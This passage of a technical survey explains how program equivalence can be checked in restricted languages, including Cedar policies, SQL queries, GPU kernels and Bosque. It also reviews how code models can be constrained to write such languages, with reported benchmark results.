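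This class contains both versions of `total`. One adds 2x to a value s for every x in the list and returns s. The other adds x to a value t and returns 2t. A checker can run them side by side and record the pair ⟨s, t⟩. The pair starts at ⟨0, 0⟩, and reading x adds x times ⟨2, 1⟩. Every reachable pair is therefore a multiple of ⟨2, 1⟩, so s always equals 2t and the programs give the same result on lists of any length. The same idea works for other programs that only do linear arithmetic. Tracking more values makes the calculation longer, but it still ends, because each new direction adds a dimension and there can't be more dimensions than values.

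### Testing polynomials at random points

A program that only adds, subtracts and multiplies computes a polynomial. Multiplying out two polynomials decides whether they are equal, but the expansions can be very long. Squaring x + 1 ten times in a row takes ten multiplications and gives a polynomial with 1,025 terms. Evaluating both programs at a random point is much faster.

The method works because a nonzero polynomial has few roots. Let P be the difference between the two polynomials, and suppose it isn't zero. If P has one variable and degree d, it has at most d roots, because every root r contributes a factor x − r. If we choose x at random from N values, the probability that x is a root is at most d/N.

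The same bound holds for polynomials in several variables, a result called the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. The degree is then the largest total power in any term, so x²y has degree 3. To see why the bound holds, let k be the highest power of x in P, and let Q be the polynomial in the other variables that multiplies xᵏ. Q has degree at most d − k. If we choose the other variables first, Q is zero with probability at most (d − k)/N, by the same argument with one variable fewer. If Q isn't zero, P becomes a polynomial of degree k in x alone, and a random x is a root with probability at most k/N. Adding the two bounds shows that P is zero with probability at most d/N.

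The calculation usually takes place modulo a large prime, commonly 2³¹ − 1, to keep the numbers small. For polynomials of degree 10, the probability of missing a difference is then at most 10/(2³¹ − 1), or about 4.7 in a billion. A second independent trial reduces this bound to about 2 in 10¹⁷.

McCarthy's example (x² + 2x + 3)(x² + 4) expands to x⁴ + 2x³ + 7x² + 8x + 12. At x = 10, both give 12,792. A generated program with 6x in place of 8x would give 12,772, which proves it wrong. The difference is 2x, so any x other than 0 would reveal the error.

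The test points must be random and chosen after the program is finished, since a program could otherwise be correct only at those points. Polynomials that are equal modulo a prime may still differ on ordinary integers. For example, (2³¹ − 1)x is always 0 modulo the prime 2³¹ − 1. Checking that the coefficients are small enough rules this out, and choosing the prime at random from a large set makes it unlikely. The bound on the number of roots also requires the modulus to be prime. In 32-bit arithmetic, which is modulo 2³², the polynomial 2³¹x(x + 1) is 0 for every x, because x(x + 1) is always even.

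Adding a single test for zero at the end makes equality undecidable over unlimited whole numbers, as the programs based on Hilbert's tenth problem showed. A nonzero polynomial is rarely 0 at a random point, so random points work very well for comparing the polynomials themselves. They are nearly useless here for the same reason, because a program that tests whether a nonzero polynomial is 0 will almost always give the same answer as one that always returns F.

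### Language classes compared

In the table, co-NP-complete means as hard as confirming that a logical formula has no solution.

| Language | What it forbids | Is equality decidable? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP as Backus defined it | Nothing essential | No | |
| FP without while or recursion | Loops | No | |
| Programs on pairs | Lists, choices, loops, arithmetic | Yes | Roughly linear time |
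| Rational functions | Copying and reordering the input | Yes | Polynomial time for one-way machines |
| Regular list functions | General loops, comparing long lists, unlimited numbers | Yes | PSPACE-complete for two-way machines |
| Polyregular functions | Insert in general, stored numbers | Open | Unknown |
| Polyregular functions that take functions as input | Insert in general, stored numbers | No | |
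| GKAT | Facts about actions, free choice, `break` | Yes | Nearly linear time for a fixed number of tests |
| KAT | Facts about actions | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Kleene algebra with commuting actions | Other facts about actions | Only if commuting is transitive | Depends on which actions commute |
| Fixed-size integers | Loops, unlimited numbers | Yes | Co-NP-complete |
| Linear integer arithmetic | Loops, products of variables | Yes | Co-NP-complete |
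| One pass over a list with linear arithmetic | Tests on computed sums, products of variables | Yes | At most exponential time |
| Polynomials | Loops, tests, division | Yes | Fast random test with a tiny risk of error; exact expansion may be exponential |
| Polynomials followed by a test for zero | Loops | No | |

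## Restricted languages in use and the checks they allow

Several systems in use can check whether two programs are equivalent because they limit what the programs can do. These programs fetch database records, do the arithmetic inside AI models, or control who may open a file. Some systems limit the operators, as FP does, while others allow almost any operator but fix the size of the data.

### Cedar

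Cedar is a language for authorization policies, which are rules about who may do what in an application. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, developed it and uses it in its own products. This policy lets people view things that belong to them:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"view", resource)
when { resource.owner == principal };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, and the resource is the thing they want to use. Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` policy applies to it and no `forbid` policy does.

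Cedar policies have no general loops and cannot change data (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024). They can compare values, look things up in sets, match text against simple patterns, and add or subtract 64-bit integers, but can multiply only by constants. A schema lists the types of users, actions and resources in the application. A validator rejects policies that do not fit the schema, such as one that reads an attribute without first checking that it exists.

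To compare two sets of policies, a tool translates both into logic and uses a solver to search for a request that one set allows and the other denies. Solvers compare short arithmetic programs in the same way, but a policy comparison must cover any number of users, teams and files. Teams can also belong to other teams, but no team may belong to itself, even indirectly, so two teams can never contain each other. Without this rule, the solver would construct such a pair and report a difference that could never occur.

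Stating the rule for all possible teams makes the problem undecidable, and the solver may then run out of time or return "unknown". A policy without loops can refer to only finitely many things, so Cutler and colleagues' tool states the rule only for those. In the condition above, they are the two teams. The equality check then always gives an answer and is sound and complete.

Cutler and colleagues first proved this on paper. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) gives a proof verified by the Lean proof checker. It includes a step missing from the earlier work, turning the solver's answer into a valid example that a person can inspect. The solver describes infinitely many teams and users, some of which may break the rules, so the tool keeps only those the policies refer to and repairs any that are invalid. The proofs run to 21,747 lines for a 2,239-line analyser, and they exposed subtle bugs during development.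 They assume that the solver is correct, and they cover only the Lean version of the analyser. AWS runs a Rust version in production and tests it against the Lean version daily on random inputs.

The check is fast. Cutler and colleagues tested it on three example applications by replacing each policy that listed several actions with one policy per action. They then repeated the test with an error in the schema, which a reviewer who read only the policies would have missed. Translating and solving took about 45 to 134 milliseconds in each case. The error added a new action that belonged to one of the listed actions. The original policy covered that action, but its replacements did not.

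Cedar's predecessor at AWS is a simpler policy language with a checker called Zelkova. According to Torlak, Zelkova is sound but not complete, yet AWS calls it a billion times a day.

### Comparing an old and a new policy

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives an example from a photo-sharing application. The old policy lets people view and comment on their own photos, and on anyone's PNG or JPEG files unless these are private. To make it easier to read, a developer splits it into three policies: one permits owners, one permits everybody to use PNG and JPEG files, and one forbids access to private files. In shorthand, the two versions are:

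```
old   owner or ((png or jpg) and not private)
new   (owner or png or jpg) and not private
```

The two versions differ when "owner" and "private" are both true. The old version is then true and the new one false, so people can no longer see their own private photos. The tool reports that the new version is "less permissive" for both viewing and commenting. If the developer removes the third policy and gives the second an exception for private files, the tool reports that the versions are equivalent.

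The tool can also report "more permissive" or "incomparable". These results help when a change is meant to alter behaviour, because an equality check would report only that the policies differ. If the new policy is less permissive, for example, the reviewer knows that it gives nobody new access.

### Cedar policies written by a language model

Since March 2026, AWS has offered a service that controls which tools an AI agent may use. Administrators can write the rules in English and have them converted to Cedar, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). One example in AWS's documentation lets a user called "refund-agent" process refunds of less than $500.

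A language model does the translation, and AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes how the service checks it. The service first validates the policy against a schema of the available tools. It then looks for policies that allow everything, deny everything or contain a contradiction, such as requiring a customer to have both gold and platinum status. It uses any problems it finds to guide a correction. AWS says this makes the policies significantly more accurate but gives no figures.

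A new rule has no reviewed version, so these checks do not compare the policy with one. If the model wrote 5,000 instead of 500 in the refund policy, the policy would pass all of them, so somebody has to read the first version. After that, the tool can compare each later version with the one they accepted.

Cedar considers one request at a time, so it cannot limit what an agent does over a whole session. At the end of July 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose policies can refer to earlier requests. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a policy with a $5,000 limit on transfers. If an agent requests three $2,000 transfers at the same moment, a policy that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has finished yet. A policy that adds up requested transfers blocks the third. The two policies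 differ by one word, so an automatic comparison would be useful. But Cedar's analysis tools do not work on conditions about the past, so AWS made Dogwood a separate language. AWS's *Temporal policies* notes that Dogwood accepts all existing Cedar policies, so users lose the analysis only if they use the new conditions.

### Database queries

SQL is the standard language for querying databases. Like an FP program, an SQL query combines a small number of operations, which filter rows, join tables, select columns or group results. But no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of SQL queries. A checker therefore has to support only part of the language, limit the size of the tables or sometimes return "unknown".

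Even very short queries can be tricky to compare. Suppose that a table R has a single column, a:

```sql
SELECT a FROM R
SELECT x.a FROM R x, R y WHERE x.a = y.a
```

The first query returns the column. The second pairs every row with every row that has the same value. If 5 occurs twice in R, the first query returns it twice and the second returns it four times.

One way to compare queries is to translate each into a formula for how often a given row appears in its result. Joining tables multiplies these counts, merging tables adds them, and a filter multiplies them by 1 for rows it keeps and 0 for rows it removes. If a value appears n times in R, the first query returns it n times and the second returns it n² times. These counts are equal only if n is 0 or 1, so the queries are equal only on tables without duplicates.

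Adding `DISTINCT` to both queries would remove duplicates from their results, but the queries would still differ if R contained a NULL, SQL's mark for a missing value. SQL does not treat one NULL as equal to another, so the second query drops a row that the first keeps. The queries are equal only if the schema rules out NULLs in this column.

Checkers can make mistakes on such details even when their methods are sound on paper. *Verifying SQL Queries using Theories of Tables and Relations* (2024) tested several checkers on query pairs from Apache Calcite, an open-source database framework that rewrites queries to make them faster. One checker, SPES, misclassified two pairs. In one of them, the queries are equal only if duplicates do not matter. SPES should have answered "unknown" for that pair because it does not support comparing queries with different structures.

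The same study extended cvc5, the solver that Cutler and colleagues used for Cedar. The extended solver found the difference that SPES missed, but when duplicate rows counted, it proved fewer pairs equal than SPES or another checker, SQLSolver. Operations that can turn different rows into identical ones, such as dropping a column, made proofs especially difficult. When the researchers altered 88 pairs so that the queries differed, cvc5 did better, because finding a database that exposes a difference is easier than proving that none exists.

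Coverage was low in earlier tests. When Qi Zhou and colleagues introduced SPES in 2020, it proved 95 of 232 Calcite pairs equal, or 41%. Later tools try to handle more of SQL. *VeriEQL* (2024) does this by checking only tables up to a certain size. If two queries differ on such tables, it produces an example. If they don't, they may still differ on larger tables. With a limit of five rows, a query that tests whether a table has more than ten rows gives the same result as one that always returns false. The VeriEQL researchers assembled 23,994 pairs, each with a user's query and a known correct one. Checking such a pair is much like comparing a generated program with a reviewed one.

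Results on the Calcite pairs need some caution because, according to *SeQLean* (2026), 393 of the 397 pairs that *VeriEQL* took from Calcite are equal. A program that always answered "equal" would be right 99% of the time. *Bound to be Complete* (2026), which presents a checker called SQLution, leaves out the Calcite pairs for this reason. It instead uses 997 pairs from Spider, a collection of English questions with correct SQL answers. Each pair consists of a query generated for a question and the correct answer, and only some of the pairs are equal. Of these SQL evaluations, this one comes closest to the proposed use for AI-written code.

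The Calcite queries are also short. *Logos* (2026) uses 389 query pairs, 236 of them from Calcite, and nine out of ten of the Calcite queries have at most ten operators. Another group of pairs comes from applications with 22 to 332 tables, and 72% of the pairs in that group contain nested queries. A checker that does well on Calcite may do much worse on these. *Logos* also deals with row order, which matters in a query for the ten latest purchases. It compares its own method, which uses guidance from a language model, with three existing checkers. Cosette has its own input language, and SQLSolver and QED accept only part of SQL.

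*SeQLean* produces proofs that Lean checks, so a wrong verdict is less likely to go unnoticed. It runs one automatic proof method on every pair of queries. If the method fails, *SeQLean* leaves a gap that Lean marks as unproved, which is equivalent to answering "unknown". But its definition of equality ignores the names of the columns in the result. An application that fetches a column by name could therefore break after switching to a query that *SeQLean* has proved equal.

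### Random tests for tensor programs

Most of an AI model's computing time goes to arithmetic on large arrays of numbers, called tensors. The programs that do this arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs) are called kernels. Even a small speed-up can save a company a lot of money, so engineers, compilers and now language models keep rewriting kernels. A simple, slow version usually exists already, so a reviewer can compare the new one with it.

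*Mirage* (2024) presents a program that searches for faster versions of tensor programs and tests each candidate against the original. The tests use random inputs and arithmetic modulo a prime, as in the random tests for polynomials. But AI models also use division and exponentials. Division is easy because every number except 0 has an inverse modulo a prime. For exponentials, the test needs a substitute that obeys the law eˣeʸ = eˣ⁺ʸ.

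The test can use powers of a suitable number. Modulo 7, the powers of 2 repeat every three steps (2, 4, 1, 2, 4, 1 and so on), so the exponent matters only modulo 3. For example, 2² × 2² is 16, which is 2 modulo 7. Adding the exponents modulo 3 gives 1, and 2¹ is also 2. The test can therefore store every input both modulo 7 and modulo 3, and use the value modulo 3 in exponents. In practice, the primes are much larger.

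With this substitute, the result of an exponential is known only modulo 7, so it cannot serve as an exponent itself. Mirage restricts the check to a class of programs called LAX, in which no calculation applies one exponential to the result of another. If a program does not fit, Mirage optimises the parts that do.

*Mirage* says that repeating the test can make the risk of error as small as desired. Driscoll and colleagues, who developed a competing method, object that the underlying test is not provably sound. Even if they are wrong, passing the test shows that two programs are very probably equal, but does not prove that they are.

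### Proofs for GPU kernels

The competing method does give proofs. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents Volta as the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. Volta allows loops and branches and does not limit kernels to a few operators, but it requires the number of threads, the tensor sizes, the memory addresses and the direction of every branch to be known in advance. A loop over 4,096 elements then always runs 4,096 times, so Volta can follow it to the end.

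Volta runs both kernels on symbols instead of numbers, which gives a formula for each output. It also checks for data races, in which two threads use the same memory in no fixed order and at least one of them writes to it. Without races, the order in which the threads run does not affect the formulas, so Volta only has to follow one order. Driscoll and colleagues verified the central step of this argument with Agda, another proof checker.

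Softmax is a good example. It turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and language models use it constantly. For two inputs, a and b, a simple kernel and a fast one might compute the first share like this, where M is the larger input:

```
simple   e^a / (e^a + e^b)
fast     e^(a−M) / (e^(a−M) + e^(b−M))
```

Subtracting M prevents the exponentials from becoming too large for the computer. To compare the two fractions, Volta can multiply each numerator by the other fraction's denominator. Both products expand to e^(2a−M) + e^(a+b−M), so the fractions are equal.

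Expanding and collecting terms like this gives a normal form, as it does for polynomials. Driscoll and colleagues prove that it works for sums of terms p·eʰ, where p and h are polynomials and no two exponents are the same (after moving constants out of the exponents). Such a sum is always 0 only if every p is 0. For one variable x, this can be shown by dividing the sum by its fastest-growing exponential. Every other term then shrinks towards 0 as x increases, so the polynomial that remains must also approach 0, and only the zero polynomial does. With that term removed, the same argument applies to the others in turn.

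Volta's check is sound and, for formulas of this kind, complete. The proof does not cover nested exponentials, which Volta handles only by simplification. FlashAttention is a fast method for a central step in language models. Volta proved three versions of it equal to a simple version, in under three minutes each. Z3, a widely used general solver, returned "unknown" on all three, even after the researchers gave it the law for multiplying exponentials.

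Volta has also checked four kernels written by AI. One computes a convolution, a common operation in image processing. A language model had improved it over 13 rounds until it ran 1.8 times as fast as the version in PyTorch, a standard AI library. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, wrote the other three, which multiply matrices. Volta proved each kernel equal to a simple version in 42 to 53 seconds. Four kernels are too few to show how often AI-written kernels are wrong, but Volta does find errors. It rejected three of the seven kernels in a well-known NVIDIA tutorial because they contain data races.

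One important limit of these proofs is that Volta treats numbers as real numbers, although computers round them. In double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Most optimisations change the order of additions, so a checker that required identical rounding would reject nearly every fast kernel.

Volta also checks only the first block of threads and assumes that the others behave the same way. The AI-written convolution divides 302,500 columns of output into blocks of 128, which leaves 36 columns for the last block. Code for such a remainder is easy to get wrong, and checking the first block does not cover it. Volta could check more blocks, but Driscoll and colleagues note that this might take too much computation for large models.

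Volta rejects kernels whose branches depend on the data, such as those that sort or choose the highest-scoring parts of a model to run. Driscoll and colleagues argue that most kernels that matter for speed meet this restriction. They cite a survey of 2,770 GPU programs, not limited to AI, in which 59.5% had memory accesses that did not depend on the data or on branches.

### Bosque

Cedar, SQL and tensor programs each serve a narrow purpose, but Mark Marron's Bosque is a general-purpose language that makes automated reasoning easier. It replaces loops with operators on whole collections, much like FP's apply-to-all. Loops are hard to check because the checker must work out what stays true from one iteration to the next. If a program instead applies "double this" to a whole list, the checker can infer immediately that the result has the same length and that each element is twice the original.

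*Toward Programming Languages for Reasoning* (2024) describes Bosque as two languages. Programmers write in the first, which resembles TypeScript, C# or Java and lets them reassign variables or return early from a function. A translator converts this code into the second, BosqueIR, which omits many features that make programs hard to analyse. Because there are no loops, for example, the translator can give a variable a new name each time its value changes, so variables in BosqueIR never change. The paper says that BosqueIR is not especially friendly to people or language models. If so, an AI might do better to write in a familiar language and let tools translate the code into the restricted one.

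Bosque still has recursion, which programmers have to mark in the code. Its programs can process lists and trees of any size, so recursion makes equality undecidable, as it does in FP. A checker for Bosque must therefore leave some pairs of programs undecided. Even with collection operators, proving that the two versions of `total` are equal would require induction.

Bosque also lets programmers state conditions that data must always satisfy, such as the order of values in a tree. A tool can try to prove that these conditions hold even when there is no reviewed program to compare against.

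### Fixed operators or fixed data

| System | Fixed set of operators? | What makes checking possible | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP | Yes | Laws, but no complete method | Equal, different or unknown |
| Cedar | Yes | No loops, and each policy refers to finitely many things | Equal or different |
| SQL checkers | Yes | Support for part of SQL, or a limit on table size | Equal, different or unknown; some only up to a size |
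| Mirage | Yes | Few operators and no nested exponentials | Probably equal, or different |
| Volta | No | Fixed sizes, addresses and branches | Equal, different or rejected; unknown for some formulas |
| Bosque | For collections | Operators instead of loops | Equal, different or unknown |

Cedar comes closest to what is proposed for FP, since it has a fixed set of operators and a complete check. But this is possible because Cedar leaves out most of what makes FP a programming language. A Cedar policy can only return yes or no, and it cannot add up a list of numbers.

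In SQL, the two versions of `total` become `SELECT SUM(2*x) FROM T` and `SELECT 2*SUM(x) FROM T`, where x is a column of table T. Leaving aside numbers too large for the database, these are equal. But a checker that treats SUM as an opaque operation lacks the law it needs to prove this, however few operators the language has. Backus's laws could not prove it for FP either.

Volta avoids the problem by fixing the size of the data. For a list of exactly three numbers, the two versions compute 2a + 2b + 2c and 2(a + b + c), and multiplying out shows that they are equal. The check needs no induction or special law about sums, but it covers only lists of length three, so a list of any other length needs a new check.

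The same approach would work for much of FP. Backus proved his two matrix multiplication programs equal for matrices of every size, but he had to find the cases and the right laws himself. For 2 × 2 matrices, each program computes four polynomials, one for each entry of the result, and a machine can compare them automatically. This would be enough for an AI model whose matrices always have the same size, but not for a library function that has to accept matrices of any size.

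## Getting a code model to write in a restricted language

The third premise is that a code model can be restricted to a small language and still do useful work. Code models are trained mostly on languages such as Python and Java, so they would have seen very little code in a small FP-like language. To enforce the restriction, a tool can check each finished program and prompt the model again if the program breaks the language's rules, block text that would break those rules as the model writes, or let the model write ordinary code and then translate it into the restricted language.

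### Checking and asking again

The simplest method treats the model as a black box. The model receives a task and a description of the language, then writes a whole program. A parser tests whether the program follows the grammar, and a type checker tests whether the types of its parts are compatible. If either test fails, the model gets the error message and tries again until a program passes both or the budget runs out.

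No program outside the language gets through, but the model may never produce one inside it. Weak models often can't use the error messages. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, 292 TypeScript programs that did not compile, along with the compiler's error messages. After the model tried to repair them, 194 still did not compile.

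### Blocking tokens as the model writes

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a symbol. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one at random according to these probabilities. Constrained decoding then checks whether the text so far, plus this token, can still be continued into a valid program. If not, the software sets the token's probability to zero, scales up the others to sum to 1, and picks again.

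Here is a grammar for a small part of FP:

```
program  =  part  or  part∘program
part     =  id  or  tl  or  +  or  ×  or  /part  or  αpart  or  (bu × number)
```

Suppose a model has to write `total`, which is /+∘α(bu × 2), but would rather write Python. If each word or symbol is one token, it might go like this:

| Text so far | Model's first choice | Check | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | sum | Not in the language | / |
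| / | + | Allowed | + |
| /+ | ( | Only ∘ or the end can follow | ∘ |
| /+∘ | map | Not in the language | α |
| /+∘α | ( | Allowed | ( |
| /+∘α( | lambda | Only bu can follow | bu |
| /+∘α(bu | × | Allowed | × |
| /+∘α(bu × | 2 | Allowed | 2 |
| /+∘α(bu × 2 | ) | Allowed | ) |
| /+∘α(bu × 2) | end | Allowed | end |

Suppose that in the third row the model gives "(" a probability of 60%, ∘ 30% and the end 10%. Blocking "(" leaves 40%, so ∘ rises to 75% and the end to 25%. The grammar only ensures that the program is in the language, so the software could still pick the end and produce /+, which adds up the list without doubling anything.

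The grammar also allows tl∘+, which always gives ⊥, because + returns a number and a number has no tail. After the model writes tl∘, a type check could stop it from writing + next.

### Type checks on unfinished programs

An ordinary compiler can't make such checks because it works on complete programs. Suppose that `num` is a number and the text so far ends in `parseInt(num`. This looks like an error because `parseInt` takes a string, but the rest of the line can still fix it. Adding `.toString()` converts the number to a string, while adding `, 10)` leaves the error in place. CodeLlama 34B, an open model from Meta, produced `, 10)` when its output was unconstrained.

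Mündler and colleagues built a checker that finds continuations of the first kind. It searches a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations that lead from one type to another. If no path leads from the current type to the required one, the checker blocks the token.

They tested the type constraint on six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters, using two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Syntax errors made up only about 6% of all compile errors, so a grammar alone would have helped little. The type constraint cut compile errors by more than half. In relative terms, the share of correct programs rose by only 3.5% for programs written from scratch and 5.0% for translations from Python, but by 37% for repairs. Running time rose by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP.

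The method is fast enough to be practical because the software checks only the token it has picked. With Gemma 2 2B, the first pick passed 99.4% of the time. When the software instead checked the whole vocabulary at every step, every task hit the five-minute limit. Either way, the software needs access to the model's token probabilities, so users of a closed model depend on the company that runs it.

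### Constraining what a program computes

*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the same idea from types to meaning. In one experiment, a model rewrites a given program to make it more readable, and the software blocks every token that would give the new program a different meaning.

ChopChop starts from the given program and a list of rewrite rules, such as a + b → b + a. It applies the rules repeatedly, up to a fixed limit, and stores all the resulting programs in an e-graph, a data structure that stores shared parts only once. At each token, it checks whether the output so far could still become one of the stored programs. One of the given programs was `start + (end - start) * scale`. With only a grammar to restrict it, CodeLlama-7B returned a program for end × scale − start × scale, which lacks the first `start`, and ChopChop would not have let the model end the program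 there.

The experiment had ten tasks, three models with 6.7 to 13 billion parameters and five settings for randomness, which makes 150 runs for each method. This is how many runs produced an equal program:

| Prompt | No constraint | Grammar only | ChopChop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 118 |
| Model told to put code between markers | 26 | 39 | 124 |
| Markers, and the rewrite rules listed in the prompt | 22 | 30 | 112 |

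The zeros are partly due to formatting, since the models kept adding explanations to their code. Listing the rewrite rules in the prompt didn't help. ChopChop's checks took between 49 and 142 milliseconds per token with CodeLlama-13B, which takes about 81 milliseconds to generate a token without the checks. The worst case, with another model, was 564 milliseconds.

This helps reviewers because the output needs no separate equality check. But the tasks were one-line formulas, and programs count as equal only if the rules can show it within the budget. Nagy and colleagues found only eight programs, out of the 600 from the plain-prompt and marker runs without ChopChop, that a person might call equal although the rules did not prove it. Longer programs would probably produce more such cases. The method also needs a program to start from, so it suits rewriting reviewed code but can't help with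 a new feature.

Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026) write in *AGDecode* that ChopChop has trouble with properties that depend on the values of variables, because it would need a separate symbol for every possible value. Their own system uses a solver to check such properties while the model writes. In C, for example, it would block `16 / num` unless the earlier code ensures that `num` is not 0, because no later code can make the division safe. When the solver returns no answer, the system must either reject a token that may be harmless or continue and check again later.

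### Writing ordinary code first

The third method lets the model think in a familiar language. Bhatia, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Code Transpilation with LLMs*, had GPT-4 translate existing code into four small specialised languages, and had a theorem prover check that each translation was equal to the original. One example is a Java loop that adds up all the numbers in a list that are below 100. The translation uses two operators, map and reduce. Split into two steps, it looks like this:

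```python
kept = map(data, lambda n: ite(n < 100, n, 0))
result = reduce(kept, lambda x, y: x + y)
```

Here `ite` means if-then-else. In FP this would be /+∘α(small → id; 0̄), where small tests whether a number is below 100.

The process has four steps:

1. The prompt contains the original code and defines each permitted operator in Python. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to write directly in one of the target languages, it invented functions that don't exist.
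2. The model proposes a translation, and a parser rejects any that uses other operators.
3. The model proposes a loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after every round of the loop. In the example, it states that after i rounds the running sum equals the map-and-reduce expression applied to the first i numbers.
4. The prover checks the invariant. Before the first round both sides are 0. Each round changes both sides by the same amount, which is the next number if it is below 100 and 0 otherwise. After the last round, i is the length of the list, so the loop and the translation give the same result.

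If a step fails, the model tries again, with up to 50 requests for translations and 10 for invariants per translation. GPT-4 solved 137 of 138 problems, missing one of the 45 translations from Java. All the programs were free of side effects, meaning they only computed a result from their inputs.

The prover still has to compare a Java program with a restricted one, so it can't settle every pair. The model makes the job easier by supplying the invariant, which is often the hardest part to find, and a wrong invariant only means another attempt. The proof gives the reviewer a version in the restricted language that a tool can compare with a reviewed program, but the proof doesn't show that the Java code was right.

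Later systems differ mainly in how much their checks cover. In *Guided Tensor Lifting*, Li, de Souza Magalhães and colleagues (2025) ask a model for ten guesses and search for similar programs, on the theory that the right answer is often close to several wrong ones. They translated 99% of a collection of C programs for array arithmetic, but their final check covers only inputs up to a certain size. Driscoll and colleagues note that C2TACO, an earlier tool of this kind, relies only on random tests. They also note that the tools with real proofs handle only sequential code, whereas a GPU kernel runs hundreds or thousands of threads at once.

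Proofs now also cover translations between two general-purpose languages. In *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) checked 519 C programs that a language model had translated into Rust. AI agents wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them. The system proved 486 translations correct, found three wrong and left 30 unsettled. With the model gpt-6.1-sol, a translation took 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91 on average. The proofs show that the Rust program does only what the C program could also do. This is weaker than equality, because if the C program divides by zero, the C rules allow anything, so any behaviour of the Rust program passes. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) describes a similar system for checking the changes a compiler makes when it optimises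 code.

### How well models write unfamiliar languages

Nobody seems to have measured how well current models write FP itself, but there are results for its relatives. Lang, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Perish or Flourish?*, gave three OpenAI models 721 programming puzzles in three functional languages, with Java for comparison. Each model had one attempt per puzzle, and GPT-5 ran with its reasoning switched off. The results, published in January 2026, show the share of puzzles solved:

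| Model | Haskell | OCaml | Scala | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14.2% | 9.4% | 19.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 36.2% | 38.8% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 52.2% | 58.4% | 61.1% |

Much of GPT-5's gap between Haskell and Java comes from programs that don't compile, which make up 24.3% of its Haskell programs and 4.6% of its Java programs. A checker can report these errors. If GPT-5 fixed all of them, and the repaired programs passed as often as those that already compile, it would solve about 56% of the puzzles in Haskell and 64% in Java. That is probably optimistic, since hard puzzles are likely to cause more compile errors. Lang and colleagues found that models could repair some mistakes when given feedback from analysis tools and instructions for common problems. They also found that the models often wrote functional code in an imperative style, which a stricter language would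 reject.

Rarer languages are a harder test. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, March 2026) reported that top models solved all 80 simple problems in Python or JavaScript but only 0–11% of them in five languages designed as jokes or puzzles. One of the five, Unlambda, is like FP in that it has no variables.

Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, repeated the test with agents that could run their programs, see the errors and revise. GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting averaged 99.7%, Claude Opus 4.6 86.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 66.3%, GPT-5.4 mini 32.5%, Claude Haiku 4.5 24.7% and Kimi K2.5 11.3%. So running code and revising it can close nearly the whole gap for a strong model but very little of it for a weak one. The new test left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow,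 so it doesn't show how well agents program in a language without variables.

The best agents often avoided writing the strange language by hand. For example, in Brainfuck, whose programs are long strings of eight symbols, Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character program that failed. It then wrote a Python program that printed a 24,500-character Brainfuck program, which passed. When the researchers forbade such generators, Opus 4.6 solved 27 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. An FP checker could allow generators, because it only has to examine the program they print.

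The researchers also tried to pass the trick on to weaker agents, first as written advice and then with a small library of working Python helpers as well. These are the Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80:

| Agent | No help | Written advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Anyone who wants models to write in a new restricted language should probably put more work into a library than into a manual.

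### What the restriction costs

Blocking tokens can make a model's programs worse. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues tested the type constraint of Mündler and colleagues on the same six models and found that it usually lowered the share of correct programs. At the least random setting, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of HumanEval tasks without the constraint and 72.3% with it.

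This happens because the checker doesn't support all of TypeScript, so it rejects some good programs. In one task, a model began to call `isPalindrome`, a function it was going to define further down. The checker doesn't allow calls to functions that don't exist yet, so after "is" the model wrote `isNaN` instead, a built-in function that tests for something else. The finished program compiled but was wrong. In other cases the model repeated itself until time ran out.

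The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they applied the constraint at different points. Mündler and colleagues kept every unconstrained program that compiled and applied the constraint only when retrying the others. Biagiola and colleagues applied it from the start, so it could also break programs that would have been fine without it.

An FP-like language avoids part of this problem because its grammar is small enough for a checker to support completely. Biagiola and colleagues tested a similar case with TOML, a simple format for configuration files. With a checker that accepted all of TOML, the share of exactly correct files rose from 31.3% to 48.1% for Gemma 2 2B and from 40.3% to 41.3% for Qwen-2.5-32B, and stayed at 62.5% for Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B. The share for Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B fell to 1.9% when the checker banned the space before an equals sign, but banning comments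 did no harm.

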